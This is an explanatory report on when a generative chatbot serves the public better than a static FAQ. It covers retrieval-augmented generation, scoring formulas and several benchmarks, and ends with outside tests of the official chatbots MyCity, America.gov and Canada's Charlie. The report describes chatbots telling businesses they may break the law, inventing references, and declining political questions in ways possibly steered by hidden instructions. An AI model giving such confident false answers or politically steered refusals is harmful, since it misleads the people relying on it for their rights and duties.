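# When a generative chatbot beats a static FAQ for public information

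## Four ways to answer a public question: pages, search, decision trees and generated text

Governments and health bodies use their websites to tell people what they are entitled to, what they owe and where to get help. They do this in four main ways. A static page, such as a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), shows every reader the same text, which officials have written and approved in advance. Site search returns a ranked list of pages for a few typed words. A decision tree asks a fixed series of questions and applies rules to the answers to select a result that officials wrote in advance. A chatbot takes a question in the person's own words and replies in a conversation.

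Chatbots come in two kinds that can look identical on screen. A scripted chatbot matches the question to an answer that people wrote beforehand. A generative chatbot uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to compose a new answer each time. ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, while an official chatbot is one that a public body offers under its own name. The UK government launched an official chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) presents it as an alternative to navigating or searching 80,000 pages of guidance.

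### One question, channel by channel

A hypothetical parent in England wants to know whether she can get free childcare. She is 30, British and single, has a two-year-old, and has been self-employed for three years. She expects to earn £1,900 over the next three months, her quiet season, and £12,000 over the tax year.

She qualifies for 30 hours of free childcare a week for 38 weeks of the year. Under the rules in *Free Childcare for Working Parents*, the government's guide to the scheme, someone of her age must normally expect to earn at least £2,643.68 in the three months after applying, and she will not. But a self-employed person who falls short may use an average over the tax year, for which £10,574.72 is enough.

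The static page contains the answer, but she has to find it. The averaging rule is in the third of the seven parts of *Free Childcare for Working Parents*, under a table of minimum incomes. The overview mentions only that parents must "earn over a certain amount". She could miss the guide altogether, or read as far as the table, compare £1,900 with £2,643.68 and give up. Several people work on the text of a guide like this. A content designer at the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, is responsible for the wording, and a subject expert in the department is responsible for the facts. *Fact checking content on GOV.UK*, last updated in 2017, tells the expert to point out an error and explain it rather than send back rewritten text. According to *Mainstream content publishing process*, amended content then goes through another internal review before publication.

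Site search uses software to order page titles and descriptions that people wrote, and no official approves the order for each query. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained in a 2025 transparency record that a Google product ranks GOV.UK pages by matching keywords, popularity and closeness of meaning, adjusted by rules that GOV.UK staff set for different types of content. Most users click one of the top three results. They rephrase about one search in four, and about one in five ends without a click. Some of those people may have read what they needed in the results list, so one in five is an upper limit on outright failure. Queries are limited to 50 characters, which leaves room for "free childcare self-employed" but not for her quiet season. Search typically fails by returning a plausible but wrong page, such as one on a different childcare scheme, and DSIT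 lists the risk that poor results could mislead people about what to do.

A decision tree spares her the reading. GOV.UK's design guide calls this format a *Smart answer* and recommends it where so many variables affect the result that a page covering them all would be long and confusing. Officials write the questions and results, and *Simple smart answer* notes that the simpler trees go through the same editorial steps as a page. For childcare there is a calculator, *Check what help you could get with childcare costs*. Any such tool can fail in cases its designers did not foresee. If a tree's questions cover income over the next three months but not self-employment, this parent will answer truthfully and get the wrong result. A tree can also become inconsistent with related pages. LITRG (2023), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, complained to a parliamentary inquiry that two official childcare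 websites differed in detail and lacked clear links to each other, and asked for a review of the guidance and the calculator together.

With a scripted chatbot she can type the question as she would ask it. HMRC, the tax authority, runs one that matches each question to one of a set of known "intents" and returns the prepared answer. HMRC's content designers write the material with staff from the supplier, Microsoft. When the match is uncertain, the assistant asks her to rephrase or offers a choice of meanings. In a March 2025 test it scored 83.03% on known intents, so it mishandled roughly one question in six even though the right answer had been prepared. That score doesn't cover questions outside the prepared set. *Using chatbots and webchat tools*, government guidance from 2020, warns that such questions may cause accuracy to drop after launch, and that improving the existing pages and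 search may be a better use of time and money.

The generative chatbot is the only one of these channels in which a parent reads sentences that no person wrote or approved. Officials wrote the underlying guidance and the model's instructions, and they tested samples of its output. In the human review section of its 2025 record on GOV.UK Chat, DSIT describes the user, who sees which pages informed the answer and is encouraged to check them. Checking the answer, which a subject expert would have done before publication, is therefore left to the parent.

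### How retrieval-augmented generation works

On its own, a language model answers from its training data, which may be out of date or wrong. Most official chatbots therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and instructs the model to answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as coupling a frozen model to outside knowledge that its owners can update. When the childcare threshold changes, staff can edit the page without retraining the model.

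Before anyone asks a question, software splits each page into passages, because whole documents are too long to compare usefully with a short question. Splitting after a fixed number of words is quick but can separate a sentence from the context that gives it meaning. In the childcare guide, for example, "You can earn less and still be eligible" appears under a heading that restricts it to people who started a business less than 12 months ago. Without the heading, it reads as a rule for everybody. Splitting pages at their headings and storing each heading with its passage helps prevent this.

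An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The question gets a vector too. A common measure of closeness, which the government's guidance *AI Insights* mentions, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's, q · p is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |q| and |p| are their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6. The software retrieves the highest scorers and often reranks them with a second model. Comparing vectors can match a question about a "sole trader" to a passage about the "self-employed". Keyword matching can miss that link, but Tang and colleagues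 call it a strong baseline that takes little computation, and many systems combine the two methods.

Next, the software puts the question and the best few passages into a single prompt, with an instruction to answer from those passages, and the model writes the answer. Guardrails, which are automatic checks that block unsuitable questions or answers, may run before and after this step, as they do in GOV.UK Chat. Finally, the system adds citations that link to the pages the passages came from. A link shows where the material came from but doesn't prove that the sentence above it follows from the page.

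In the newer, "agentic" form of RAG, the model decides whether to search, what for and how often. The stages are the same and can go wrong in the same places. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system like those in commercial use, ran it on several thousand test questions and sorted its errors into 16 types by the stage that caused them. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage with the answer because it said "the country" instead of naming the Philippines. The system then replied with generalities about geography and climate, so a reader would have had no sign that anything was missing.

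### False, incomplete, or right for somebody else

People use the word "hallucination" loosely for all such failures. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning widened from text that the supplied source does not support to anything factually wrong, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates the two into failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality. For public information, the most useful definition is the plain one in the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), which is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A separate term, groundedness, is then needed for how far an answer says only what the retrieved passages support.

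An answer's groundedness doesn't determine whether it is true. If a chatbot tells the parent that she qualifies because new businesses may earn less, the rule it cites has a source, but the reason is wrong for someone who has been trading for three years. If retrieval fails to find the averaging rule and the model supplies it from its training data, the answer is true but ungrounded. A high groundedness score therefore rules out invented claims, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

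Sometimes a chatbot should decline to answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as refusing to answer and counts mixtures of answering and refusing as partial abstention. Leung and colleagues describe a system that should have abstained. They asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing, although the retrieved text did not mention fundraising. A benefits chatbot that made the same mistake would tell someone they were not entitled to a benefit when the guidance didn't cover their question. Abstaining avoids false answers, but it also lowers the answer rate, the share of questions within a chatbot's remit that it answers.

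Outside testers have found false and incomplete answers in GOV.UK Chat. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a reply that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, when such a gift can create a tax bill. Which?, the consumer organisation, got a fair outline of the tax on rent, but the answer left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and their actual expenses.

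The hardest error to notice is an answer that would be right for someone in different circumstances. LITRG asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot said no, which may be wrong if the person has other income, because the £35,000 limit applies to total income. The answer went on to suggest checking, but LITRG worried that people would stop at the first line. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a similar test, reported by The Times, about tax-free childcare for someone whose income rises by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot replied that no upper limit affected them at that level. The person might well stay eligible, since the limit excludes only incomes above £100,000, but £50 of taxable savings interest might put them over it. The chatbot neither mentioned the limit nor asked about other income.

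Static pages carry this risk in another form. They print the rules for everybody and leave each reader to pick out the right one.

### Four yardsticks and a chain

An accurate answer is true, leaves out nothing that would change the result, and fits the person who asked. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) scores factual accuracy and factual completeness separately for this reason.

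Accessibility is whether people can get to the channel and use it, including people with disabilities, limited English or low literacy. A generative chatbot helps by accepting everyday language, but at its launch GOV.UK Chat required a smartphone app and an account, which the website does not. Cost includes writing, checking and running the channel, minus the savings from avoided calls, which are telephone calls people don't make because the channel answered their question. Legal responsibility concerns who bears the loss when somebody relies on a wrong answer. LITRG advises users that they remain responsible for complying with the tax rules and should take screenshots of what the chatbot tells them.

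None of the four yardsticks says directly whether the parent ends up with a nursery place. For that it helps to multiply three chances:

chance of a good outcome = chance of reaching an answer × chance it is right for this person × chance the person understands and acts on it

Each chance applies only to the people who got through the previous step. "Right for this person" describes the text the person sees, so someone who misreads a correct page fails at the last step. The figures below are invented.

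| Invented figures for 1,000 eligible parents | Static page | Generative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching an answer | 50% | 80% |
| Chance it is right for this person | 98% | 85% |
| Chance the person understands and acts on it | 70% | 75% |
| Good outcomes | 343 | 510 |
| Parents who receive a wrong answer | 10 | 120 |

The page's text is much more accurate, but the page does worse overall because half the parents never reach it. Tests that ask a model questions and mark its replies mainly measure the middle row. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate, but it does not measure the last row. Take-up figures have the opposite limitation. MadeForMums' *New GOV.UK AI tool launches to help parents check childcare funding* reports that more than 100,000 eligible families in England do not use their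 funded hours, but that total does not show which step went wrong or whether the families wanted the hours.

The chatbot's lead in the table also depends on the quality of search and the harm done by wrong answers. If better search raised the page's reach from 50% to about 74%, the two would tie. A parent who finds nothing can keep looking or call, whereas one who gets a confident wrong answer may stop there. The chatbot produces 167 more good outcomes than the page and 110 more wrong answers, so the page comes out ahead again if a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a good outcome does good.

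## Tests of general-purpose chatbots on government, election and health questions

The closest real figures to the chatbot's invented 85% come from benchmarks, in which researchers ask several models a fixed set of questions and mark the answers. Most benchmarks test general-purpose chatbots. These matter whatever governments build, because about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. A benchmark score of 80% can mean either that four answers in five were right or that the average answer met four-fifths of the marking criteria.

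### Marking an answer claim by claim

CitizenQuery-UK, released in February 2026, was the first benchmark for everyday questions about UK government services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues built it at the Open Data Institute (ODI) in London and describe it in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026). They copied the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, write questions and reference answers from each page. The model wrote the questions as if they came from people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, in a style based on real posts from Reddit and similar forums. The benchmark has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on 16 subjects, including benefits, tax and driving.

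The team tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500. A small classifier set aside any reply that declined to answer. The model Llama 3.1 8B then split each remaining reply into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. For example, "You get 30 hours a week for 38 weeks" contains two claims. Llama compared each claim with the facts in the reference answer and marked it as supported or unsupported.

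Four numbers follow from those marks. If K is the number of facts in the reference answer, C the number of claims in the reply and S the number of supported claims, then:

precision = S / C

recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

verbosity = C − K

Precision is the share of the reply that the reference supports. Recall is meant to measure how much of the reference the reply covers, and the formula caps it at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, so it falls sharply if either is low.

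Suppose the reference answer for the self-employed parent contains 10 facts about free childcare, and a chatbot replies with 20 claims, 17 of them supported. Precision is 17/20, or 0.85. Recall is 17/10, capped at 1. F1@K is 1.7/1.85, or about 0.92, and verbosity is +10.

Despite the high score, the parent could still come away thinking she doesn't qualify. Recall counts supported claims, whichever facts they relate to. All 17 could concern the hours, the weeks, the child's age and the ordinary income threshold, and the reply would still score 0.92 if it left out the one fact she needs, the averaging rule for self-employed people. Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K partly to stop a model from inflating its score by repeating one correct fact, but the formula doesn't prevent this. A reply consisting only of ten supported repetitions of a single fact would score a perfect 1.

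The published averages suggest that the problem is not small, although the team's human checkers found that claims within a reply rarely overlapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a mean F1@K of 0.87 and made nearly 17 more claims per reply than the reference contained. With 10 reference facts, those averages imply about 27 claims, at least 20 of them supported. Twenty claims can't each match a different one of 10 facts, so either many overlapped or Llama passed claims that the reference didn't support.

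The metric can also be too harsh. Reference answers average about 500 characters, so a true and useful statement from elsewhere on GOV.UK counts as unsupported if the reference omits it.

### What the averages hide

Without examples to copy, the 11 models had mean scores between 0.75 and 0.87. This table gives the results for five of them.

| Model, without examples | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Surplus claims per reply | Abstention |
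|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

A model could average 0.81 by scoring 0.81 on every question, with a few unsupported claims each time, or by scoring 1 on 81 questions out of 100 and 0 on the rest, so a mean of 0.81 doesn't show that 81% of answers were correct. ChatGPT 5.2 was closer to the second pattern. Half its answers scored above 0.95, better than Claude Haiku's typical answer, but it had more very bad answers, which pulled its mean below Claude's. The bad answers matter most for a public service, and users can't tell which kind they have received. These means can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy score, which comes from different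 questions and a different marking scheme.

Majithia and colleagues also gave the models three sample answers in the concise style they wanted. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. The team concluded that the models had cut material that GOV.UK supports. But this is weak evidence that short answers serve people worse, because the metric favours long answers. Every extra supported claim raises recall until it reaches the cap.

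The models almost never declined to answer. The highest abstention rate was 1.4% without the sample answers and 1.6% with them. The classifier used to detect abstentions wrongly flags about one valid answer in 150, so most of the rates are too low to distinguish from zero. Qwen generated each question from a page that contains the answer, so a model with the right information did not need to abstain. The low rates are worrying only because some answers scored so badly. The ODI argues that no advice is better than bad advice, which is true if the person then looks somewhere else.

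Several features of the design limit what the scores can show. No members of the public took part. The models answered from memory, without web search or retrieval, so the scores probably understate what people get from a chatbot that looks things up. But each question was written from a single page, which makes it easier than a real question that spans several and could inflate the scores. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model and was also one of the 11 models tested. Some of the reference answers are also faulty. One published example tells an employer that a payment from HMRC typically takes three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details, although ten days is shorter than three weeks. A chatbot that put this correctly might lose marks.

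### Rules that have changed

Web search ought to fix a model's out-of-date answers, and *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested how far it does so for election information. The audit, conducted for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 responses in June 2026. It put 20 questions for each of ten US states to six models with web search, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions about matters such as registration, identification and postal voting, and the other five contained false or misleading claims.

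Analysts marked each reply to the ordinary questions as a whole, against answers they had compiled from official sources. A reply passed only if it was accurate, current and complete enough to act on. This measure is much closer than F1@K to a share of correct answers, and the results were worse. In English, 71% of replies passed, 16% were incomplete and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% passed and 18% were outdated or wrong. Most of the gap between the languages came from replies that got the main point right but left out a deadline or an exception.

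The choice of model made a large difference. GPT-5.5 passed on 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 84%, while the other four scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3.

Many errors involved rules that had recently changed. Arizona voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the mismatch. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days, which could lead a voter to act too late. On a Pennsylvania question about mistakes on postal ballots, all six models missed a 2025 court ruling in at least one language. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the Arizona errors to a shortage of easy-to-find current information. If they are right, a voter using a search engine could find the same outdated pages.

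A model may not use web search even when it is switched on. Replies that cited no sources probably came from models that hadn't searched, and only about a third of these replies were complete. But citing more sources didn't help. The two best models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources and took 95% of them from government, and Gemini, which cited the most and took only 38% from government.

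What a chatbot omits can depend on how the question is worded. Utah asks postal voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, chatbots mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 replies. Of 36 replies to three broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. A voter who didn't already know to ask about the rule would probably not hear of it.

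The models did better with the loaded questions, rejecting the false claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. A language model graded these replies, and analysts checked a 5% sample. Journalists have debunked the best-known claims about election fraud many times, so the models had more material to draw on than for a question about Arizona's signature deadline, which few articles cover.

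De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, so the 71% isn't a national average. They also ran each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer connections instead of the apps that voters use. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI separately and also found incomplete answers. According to its announcement, the two sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* says chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes of earlier models but still give a less complete picture than state and local sources.

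### Answers that depend on the person

Benefits questions are also difficult because the right answer often depends on facts the person hasn't mentioned. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on SNAP, the main US food benefit, which is federally funded but run by states and sometimes counties. Policy experts checked 459 scenarios and wrote roughly seven marking criteria for each. The published scores come from 230 of those scenarios.

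As of October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.9%. It worked for an average of 30 minutes on each question, longer than most people would wait. Newer models didn't always score higher, as GPT-6.1 Sol got 59.3% and the older GPT-5.5 got 60.9%.

These percentages are the share of criteria met. In June, when the top score was 71.7%, Vals AI said the leading model gave correct answers 71.7% of the time. But a model could reach that score by meeting about five of the seven criteria on every question, without ever giving a complete answer. The marking is also uncertain. The model that marked the answers agreed with human experts on 80.6% of 124 sampled criteria. When they disagreed, it was too strict 15 times and too lenient seven times, so the true scores may be a few points higher.

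Vals AI ran the models with and without web search, and with and without a conversation in which another model played the client. In the current version of the benchmark, the average score was 28% with neither, 33% with search alone, 53% with conversation alone and 58% with both. Vals AI concludes that asking follow-up questions helps a chatbot much more than searching does.

There are reasons to doubt the size of that effect. In the June version, conversation raised the average only from 43% to 50%, about as much as search did. The simulated client may also be giving the chatbot more help than a real client could, since real clients don't know what they ought to ask. Vals AI publishes one conversation in full, about how long unspent benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The client model's instructions included the points that a good answer should make, and its follow-up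 questions covered several of them, such as which expiry rule Missouri uses and how notice would arrive.

For *Confidently Wrong* (2026), researchers gave models the text of the UK's naturalisation rules and a structured list of facts about each applicant. Every frontier model tested on the English-language requirement got all the cases right, but the small GPT-5-nano got only 48.8% right. The paper also reports that frontier models failed when exceptions had exceptions of their own. In *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, Ponak found accuracy of around 40% when GPT-4.1 Mini, another small model, answered SNAP questions from memory. Other small models in the same pilot generally handled basic income limits but struggled with recent changes and state variations. These tests suggest that a good model can usually apply a simple rule correctly if it has the right rule and the relevant facts,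 so much of the work in building a benefits chatbot is getting it that information.

### Health questions written to be hard

In the most widely reported health result, pairs of experts judged 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers to be problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller and colleagues, 2026, BMJ Open) tested five chatbots with 50 questions each. It counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance towards ineffective treatment or harm.

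The figure doesn't describe ordinary use in late 2026. The answers date from February 2025, and all five companies have released newer models since. The researchers also chose subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* acknowledges that this approach may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition.

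Tests of newer models give mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) covers four chatbots' answers to 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The researchers judged none of the answers potentially harmful. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026), five chatbots answered 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. Their answers were broadly useful, but each chatbot gave some potentially harmful advice. These studies differ too much from Tiller's in subject and marking scheme to show how fast chatbots are improving.

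Chatbots also still invent references, so someone who tries to check an answer may find that the source doesn't exist. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026), between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated. Claude avoided much of this risk by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions.

### The official page as answer key

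None of these tests compared chatbots with a static page. For CitizenQuery-UK, Majithia and colleagues generated the reference answers from GOV.UK, and for the election audit, de la Fuente and colleagues checked theirs against the websites of state election authorities. A current official page would therefore get full marks in either test by definition, even if hardly anyone could find it.

The Missouri conversation shows how misleading this can be. The chatbot reported that it could find no Missouri source stating which of two expiry rules the state uses. It advised the client to spend each deposit within nine months, which was safe under either rule. If its search was thorough, the state's website would not have answered the question either, so the chatbot's answer was better than the static alternative even though it met three of the five criteria. The static alternative was better for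 the Arizona question, because an up-to-date official page would have given voters the right deadline, while five of the six models gave the wrong one in at least one language.

High scores wouldn't show that a chatbot works better than an FAQ either, because people can misread a good answer or leave out a fact it depends on. A fair comparison would give similar people the same problem, send some to the FAQ page and others to the chatbot, and check what each group then understood or did.

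## Outside tests of official government chatbots

The public body that runs an official chatbot chooses its source pages, hidden instructions and guardrails, and any of these can make the answers better or worse than a benchmark of the model alone would suggest. Journalists and auditors have tested three official chatbots by asking them questions as any member of the public could. New York City's MyCity and the US government's America.gov compose their answers with language models, while Canada's tax chatbot, Charlie, was scripted when it was tested. The testers asked few questions and chose them themselves, so their results show that serious errors happen but not how often.

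### New York's MyCity

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot for small business owners in October 2023. It used Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI*, a March 2024 investigation by the technology newsroom The Markup, described the chatbot's answers as often incomplete and at worst "dangerously inaccurate". The Markup's follow-up a few days later, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, lists three of the test questions.

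| Question | MyCity's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business take its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Can a landlord turn away a tenant who pays with a housing voucher? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances |

The voucher question can be compared directly with a static page, because Quartz, a business news site, reported that the city's own website stated the rule correctly. Discrimination over a tenant's lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance, has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. A landlord who found that page would have been better informed than one who asked the chatbot. For tips and cash, the reporting shows what the law is but not whether any of the 2,000 business pages stated it.

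Out-of-date information is unlikely to have caused the errors. Arizona's signature deadline had changed recently, but New York's cash law was three years old when MyCity launched, and its voucher rule was about 15 years old. Retrieval may have missed the right passage. The voucher rule may also have been missing from the chatbot's 2,000 source pages, since those were business pages and the rule is about housing. In that case the chatbot should have declined to answer.

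In all three answers, the chatbot told businesses they could do something illegal. A business that acts on the answer risks a penalty, but a waiter loses the tips and a tenant loses the flat, and neither saw the conversation or had a chance to check it. Any estimate of the harm from wrong answers has to include people who never used the chatbot.

The chatbot's replies to the same question also varied. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a firm no. The Markup then asked twice in the same words and got two replies that were drastically different from the one the lawyer got. City staff may have been changing the chatbot at the time, but a tester who asks a question once still sees only one of the answers that people might get.

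Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but he kept the chatbot online while staff worked on it. In Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), a spokesperson for the city's technology office pointed out that the site labelled the chatbot a pilot and told users to double-check its answers, and said it had already given thousands of people accurate answers. That could well be true, but a chatbot that is right 95 times in 100 will soon give thousands of correct answers and can still get all three of these laws wrong. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to check the chatbot's answers to a representative sample of users' questions.

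After the investigation, the city made its warnings more prominent, telling people on the chatbot's page to check every answer against the links and not to treat replies as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it replied that they could. The warning also removes much of the chatbot's benefit, because a person who checks every answer has to read the static page anyway, although a good link saves them from searching for it.

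Staff later improved some of the answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By January 2026 users had to accept its limitations before they could type anything. That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. By February 4 the city had taken it offline and posted a notice that the beta test had ended, directing visitors to its ordinary website, NYC.gov, instead. The website helps business owners only if they can find the right page, and none of the tests measured how many do.

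### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov, a generative chatbot for questions about the whole federal government, on September 29, 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. At launch it could only answer questions, because federal agencies had not yet connected their services to it (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). The next version, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete forms, applications and renewals.

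America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources", but an answer grounded in those sources can still be false. Gounder (2026), a doctor and epidemiologist, asked its chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects for CBS News. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reports that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong.

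Almost any chatbot would make at least one mistake in a test of that length. If e is the chance of an error on each question and n is the number of questions, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time has an 85% chance of making at least one error in 37 questions, and one that is wrong 20% of the time has a chance of over 99.9%. Finding errors therefore does little to distinguish a fairly good chatbot from a poor one. Autism and vaccines are also among the most disputed subjects in American health policy, so even a count of the errors could not be used to predict how well a chatbot answers questions about passports or pensions.

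These subjects do expose a weakness in relying on official sources. America.gov's health answers cite agencies under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025), from the health policy research organisation KFF, says the new text falsely asserts that a link cannot be ruled out. Scientists said the suggestion had no basis in evidence, according to Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*.

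A chatbot that answered faithfully from that page would repeat the error and cite a government website for it. A general-purpose chatbot that draws on the wider medical literature might do better than both the page and a chatbot limited to it, and vaccines were one of the two subjects on which the chatbots in Tiller's study did best. Limiting a chatbot to official sources keeps out unreliable websites, but it also prevents the chatbot from correcting official mistakes. MyCity, by contrast, was wrong about housing vouchers even though the city's website was correct.

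America.gov, the chatbot President Trump launched, at first used official records to contradict him on political subjects. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, describes how its answers changed. Asked on launch day about fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." That day it still used official price data to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

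The change was patchy and, for at least one user, brief. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) describes tests by staff at the news site Axios on September 30. Lotz asked who won the 2020 election at about 9:15 a.m. and got a refusal, as did an editor in New Jersey. A colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. In Florida, different wordings of the question sometimes brought different responses. By the time Axios published the story that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the first day.

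Legum calls the refusals censorship. Somebody may have rewritten the chatbot's hidden instructions, but the refusals could also have more innocent causes. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Axios that when a question is close to what a model treats as too political, chance could determine whether the model answers it. Gemini and Grok might also handle such a question differently, or some users might have received stored answers, which America.gov can reuse for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance could explain the pattern but thought the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president wants. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The chatbot refused to share its instructions when Axios asked about them.

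A static page would have made the change easier to trace. When the CDC rewrote its autism page, it put a new date on the page, and Patient Care Online (2025) could cite the version updated on November 19, 2025. Anyone with an earlier copy could compare the two line by line. Readers can learn from a date that a page was revised, but not what changed or why, and few of them look at it. On America.gov, people asked about the same election on the same morning and got contradictory responses, with no public record of a change in the chatbot's instructions to explain them. The first day's answers survive in screenshots that journalists and politicians posted. A government could make such changes much easier to trace by publishing its chatbot's instructions with dates and repeating a fixed set of questions after every change.

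A government chatbot's hidden instructions shape its answers to everyday questions, such as those about Medicare, as well as to questions few people need it to answer, such as who won an election. Journalists are much less likely to notice if a Medicare answer changes overnight.

### Canada's Charlie

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which examines federal departments on behalf of Parliament, looked at the tax authority's telephone lines in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). The auditors tested human staff and also asked Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, six tax questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately. Other publicly available AI chatbots, which the auditors don't name, answered five accurately.

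The Charlie that the auditors tested was rule-based, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains, and its replies were brief, with little context. Its result therefore doesn't show a failure of generative AI, and is weak evidence that composed answers are better than scripted ones. Between them, Charlie and the other chatbots gave seven right answers and five wrong ones. If someone dealt those 12 results at random into two groups of six, the groups would differ by three or more right answers about one time in four. Even if the six questions had been a random sample of what taxpayers ask, the 95% confidence interval for Charlie's accuracy, based on two right answers out of six, would run from 4% to 78%.

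The auditors tested the human agents much more thoroughly. They made 167 calls between February and May 2025, asking tax questions that didn't concern any particular person's account. They also graded a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public.

| Answers from human agents | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' general questions, accurate | 17% | 56% | 54% |
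| Auditors' general questions, complete | 17% | 33% | 31% |
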